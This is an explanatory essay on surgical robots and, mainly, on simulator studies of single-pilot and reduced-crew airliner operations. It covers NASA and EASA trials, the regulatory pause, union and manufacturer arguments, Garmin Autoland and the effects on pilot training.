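Most of these proposals assume that a surgeon can take over. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that surgeons will still lead the operation while their work shifts towards supervision and high-level decisions. It also warns that AI could make it unclear who is in charge. Hashimoto and colleagues want hospitals to credential the clinicians who use AI, and surgeons to tell patients about their training and experience with it.

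A hospital should require a surgeon who runs the robot to have recently done the robot's step herself, on both ordinary and difficult patients, as well as to hold credentials for the robot. She can know its software well and still be out of practice at the step. Any cutoff for "recently" will be a guess until someone measures how fast surgical skill fades. If she cannot do the step, a colleague who can should be in the operating room before the robot starts, because there is little time to find one once an artery is clamped or a duct is half cut.

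## Simulator trials of airliners with one pilot at the controls

Airliners fly most of a long route on autopilot while two pilots watch. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot do this alone. Researchers have tested the idea in simulators before any airline has tried it with passengers.

### The two proposals

In extended minimum crew operations, both pilots would be at the controls for take-off, climb, descent and landing. During the cruise, one would sleep while the other flew alone. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that two can stay on duty while others rest, and the proposal is meant to reduce their number. Single-pilot operations would leave one person in charge for the whole flight, perhaps with help from the ground.

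European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner, as Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) explain in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. One pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to recover. The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise would extend the other's break to about two and a half hours, including time to wake up and be briefed.

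Some people expect single-pilot airliners to lead to airliners with no pilot. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, cites a NASA director who asked whether flying with one pilot was a logical step towards flying with none.

### What NASA's crews did without a second pilot

In 2017 Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA published a study of 36 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. The pilots flew from Denver to Albuquerque as a normal two-pilot crew, as a crew with one pilot resting, or alone. The resting pilot wore a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the flight until the other pilot called for help. The researchers introduced six kinds of failure, including false airspeed readings, a fuel leak and a rudder trim that moved by itself.

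Every simulated flight ended in a safe landing, but Werfelman (2018) reports in *Cutting Back?* that lone pilots had a significantly higher workload when something failed, and that they dropped tasks and skipped steps. Normal crews also made errors. Pilots flying alone made more errors than those with a resting colleague, though the researchers had not finished analysing them. The pilots rated flying alone as unacceptably unsafe even when nothing went wrong.

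In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe one of the failures in detail. Six crews of each kind lost one of the aircraft's main hydraulic systems just before the descent. Normal crews started the correct checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, and the other crews after about three minutes. When the captain was resting, most of the delay came from the experiment, which kept him away for two minutes. Five of the six first officers did not start the checklist before he returned. Pilots with no colleague to call were slow because they had to steer while looking for the right page.

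Two of these lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other flew for almost ten minutes without an autopilot while he worked through the problem, and the aircraft descended 12,000 feet. Air traffic control had cleared him to descend, but he had not expected the descent to start.

Bringing back the resting pilot caused a different mistake. One first officer had the checklist open on his lap but did not say how far he had got. The returning captain assumed the first part was complete, so nobody switched off the overheating pumps or turned on the standby rudder system.

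The workload ratings for this failure did not differ significantly between the three kinds of crew. With six flights of each kind, only a large difference would have shown up, and a hydraulic leak is easier to handle than a runaway rudder trim. Because the cockpit had no new equipment to help a lone pilot, the study is good evidence of what a second pilot contributes today, but it cannot show whether a redesigned cockpit could make up for the absence of one.

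### Waking to an engine fire

EASA, the European regulator, commissioned its own study from Dutch and German research centres. One of its worries was sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes five crews who arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning. The first officer slept in his seat while the captain flew. In three crews, the captain had to wake him after 67 minutes because their destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned rest and had the same engine fire 40 minutes after it ended.

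Both groups pressed the fire button about a minute after the warning. But one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work. The team recorded the sleep of two of the woken pilots. They had slept for only 38 minutes on average and had woken from light sleep, so a pilot woken from deep sleep at night could be in a worse state.

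Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several of the pilots flying thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They had slept little before the test and could not have coffee or food, which would normally help them stay alert. Still, in an emergency, a groggy pilot could have to work with an exhausted one.

### Decisions over the Atlantic

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew's captain waited in another room, awake, while the other pilot flew. To imitate recovery from sleep, captains who were called back had to wait 15 minutes before touching the controls or taking part in decisions.

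In one scenario, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, improved and then had a heart attack, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the obvious place to land. Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until the doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Pilots who called early tended to have less work because they could share the planning, but one of them still had a very high workload because his crew chose a nearby airport.

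On the other flight, two hydraulic systems failed. The lone pilots' median rating for mental demand was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3 for the medical case. Two pilots gave the maximum and two gave zero. All the lone pilots carried out the checklist correctly, although one switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because an alarm sounded.

In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and the crews later changed four of those choices. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it was closed, and found his mistake while explaining his plan to the captain. Not every change corrected an error, because several airports were reasonable choices.

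In 11 flights the captain broke the 15-minute rule. He was wide awake, so the wait may have seemed pointless. But a captain who has just woken up may feel equally able to help and be less able to judge whether he is ready.

### Why the study could not show equal safety

A second pilot notices when the first becomes ill. In an older simulator experiment cited by Rutten, Zon and Roelen, noticing took 90 seconds on average when the signs were subtle. They found no instrument that could detect as wide a range of problems as a colleague can. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average.

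Sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask. The lone pilot also could not leave his seat for two and a half hours, although healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

The third main difficulty was the loss of cross-checking. Software can check some predictable actions, such as which engine a pilot is about to shut down, but the researchers found no replacement for a colleague who questions a decision. They concluded in June 2025 that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

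That conclusion is weaker than saying the proposal is more dangerous. Neither simulator experiment included normal two-pilot flights for comparison, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to add. The experiments tested only the cruise proposal. Flying alone from departure to arrival is harder to justify because there is no second pilot on board to wake.

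### Manufacturers, unions and regulators

EASA paused its work towards new rules after the report, and in late 2026 large airliners still need two pilots in Europe and the United States. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants first, including systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. *Single-pilot airline operations* records that most major manufacturers had been working on single-pilot aircraft and that Embraer had announced plans for one. Airbus was expected to continue its research after the decision, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

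The manufacturers' best argument is that EASA's conclusion applies only to current cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the agency's report as taking "the current cockpit design" as its reference. A new design could make the aircraft descend automatically when cabin pressure fails, keep the autopilot working after a serious fault and suggest a suitable airport. Pilots in the A350 trial said that the hydraulic failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus, so design does matter. But regulators cannot give credit for equipment whose details they have not seen, and better automation would not by itself keep a bored pilot awake.

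Pilots' unions argue that accident records understate the value of the second pilot because they include the errors crews make but not the errors crews catch. The NASA results support this. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, has gone further, telling the UN's aviation body that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. No simulator trial has shown this to be true of every possible design. Unions also have jobs to protect, although that does not make their evidence wrong. A second pilot does not guarantee safety. Air France 447 crashed with two pilots at the controls, and the captain, who had returned from his rest, could not save it.

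EASA holds that whoever removes a safeguard should prove that the replacement is as good. This is reasonable when passengers have no say in the matter, but the proof would be hard to obtain. If a lone pilot made a fatal mistake in one emergency out of 1,000, researchers would have a 98% chance of seeing none in 18 simulated flights. They would need about 3,000 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Manufacturers will probably have to show that each of the second pilot's tasks has an adequate replacement, and use simulators to look for tasks they have missed.

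Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected no financial gain from longer duty hours, because they saw no sign that regulators would relax the limits. Pilots in Munich worried about safety if regulators did relax them. If a flight depended on both pilots getting their planned rest, waking a colleague could leave the crew unable to reach the destination legally, which would give the lone pilot a strong reason not to ask for help.

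### A system that lands when the pilot cannot

Some light aircraft already carry a much narrower replacement for the pilot. The American company Garmin received its first approval for Autoland, an emergency landing system, in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically when the pilot does not respond or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses a runway based on distance, weather, fuel and runway length, flies there while avoiding high ground and bad weather, and announces the emergency by radio. After touchdown it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can take over at any point by pressing the autopilot disconnect button, but must then immediately handle all the flying.

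Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system started automatically and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The two pilots, who had no passengers, were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. According to their company, Buffalo River Aviation, they chose to leave the system on because of the cloud, ice and mountains around them. The flight showed that Autoland can complete an emergency landing, but it did not test how well the system detects an unconscious pilot.

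Autoland has a lower standard to meet than a single-pilot airliner. If the only pilot has collapsed, the alternative is usually a crash, so even an imperfect landing system saves lives. Pilots also lose no practice as long as they fly every ordinary trip themselves, but they would if they began switching Autoland on in difficult weather.

A similar system in an airliner could take over if the pilot collapsed. It would not help if the pilot was awake and had chosen a closed airport, because nothing would trigger it.

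### What a lone pilot would have to practise

Existing simulators could teach most of the new procedures. In NASA's simulated hydraulic failure, a lone pilot first had to turn the working autopilot back on and check its mode before opening the checklist. Some pilots in Munich read the checklist aloud even when alone, which made it harder to skip a line. Crews would also need to practise what to do when the resting pilot returns. The pilot flying would state what had failed, which steps were complete and why he had chosen a particular airport, and the other would then question the choice.

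Calling for help early is the hardest thing to rehearse in a simulator. A first officer there loses nothing by waking the captain about a passenger who turns out to be fine. On a real flight, the same call might annoy the captain and disrupt the rest schedule, and several pilots said they would probably wait longer before making it. Airlines could make the decision easier by setting clear criteria and promising never to penalise an unnecessary call.

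None of this would maintain manual skills, which fade without practice even in today's two-pilot crews.

### Learning beside a captain

First officers learn a large part of the job by watching a captain and talking through decisions. Pilots in the A320 trial feared that long periods alone would reduce this learning. ALPA, the American pilots' union, also argues in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) that a two-pilot crew improves learning.

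Suppose a first officer flies 600 hours a year on ten-hour flights, and each pilot sleeps for two and a half hours per flight. Under the cruise proposal, he would spend 150 hours a year asleep and 150 alone at the controls. On flights with three pilots, he also sleeps but has someone beside him whenever he is flying, so the proposal would mean 150 fewer hours a year working alongside another pilot. He might learn to make his own decisions while alone, but nobody would see his mistakes or suggest a better choice.

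If airliners had one pilot for the whole flight, the first officer's job would disappear, and a newcomer would have to command an airliner from the first day. Airlines could keep some two-pilot flights for training, but they would save less money. Simulators could cover the emergencies that instructors think of, but experienced pilots also know things that are in no checklist. In NASA's trials, some crews used uneven engine thrust to balance their fuel, or remembered a suitable airport that airlines seldom use. A first officer can learn such things from a captain during a quiet cruise, but cruise is the part of the flight that manufacturers want to give to one pilot first.
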